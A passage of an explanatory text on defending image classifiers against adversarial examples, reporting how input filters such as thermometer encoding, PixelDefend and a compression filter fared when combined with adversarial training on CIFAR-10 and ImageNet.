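The third reply is to combine the filter with robust training, which has had mixed results. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, seemed to raise an adversarially trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 80%. The stand-in attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The defenders had trained the network against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one. PixelDefend did not improve an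 adversarially trained network either.

Räber and colleagues applied high-realism CRDR to the inputs of 11 of the most robust ImageNet networks available. It lowered every network's accuracy, by 4 to 6 percentage points under attack at ε = 4/255 and by 1 to 3 points on clean images. They suggest that compression may discard features these networks had learned to rely on. None of the 11 had trained with the compression in place, whereas Stalder and colleagues used their filter throughout training, which may be why their networks benefited from it.
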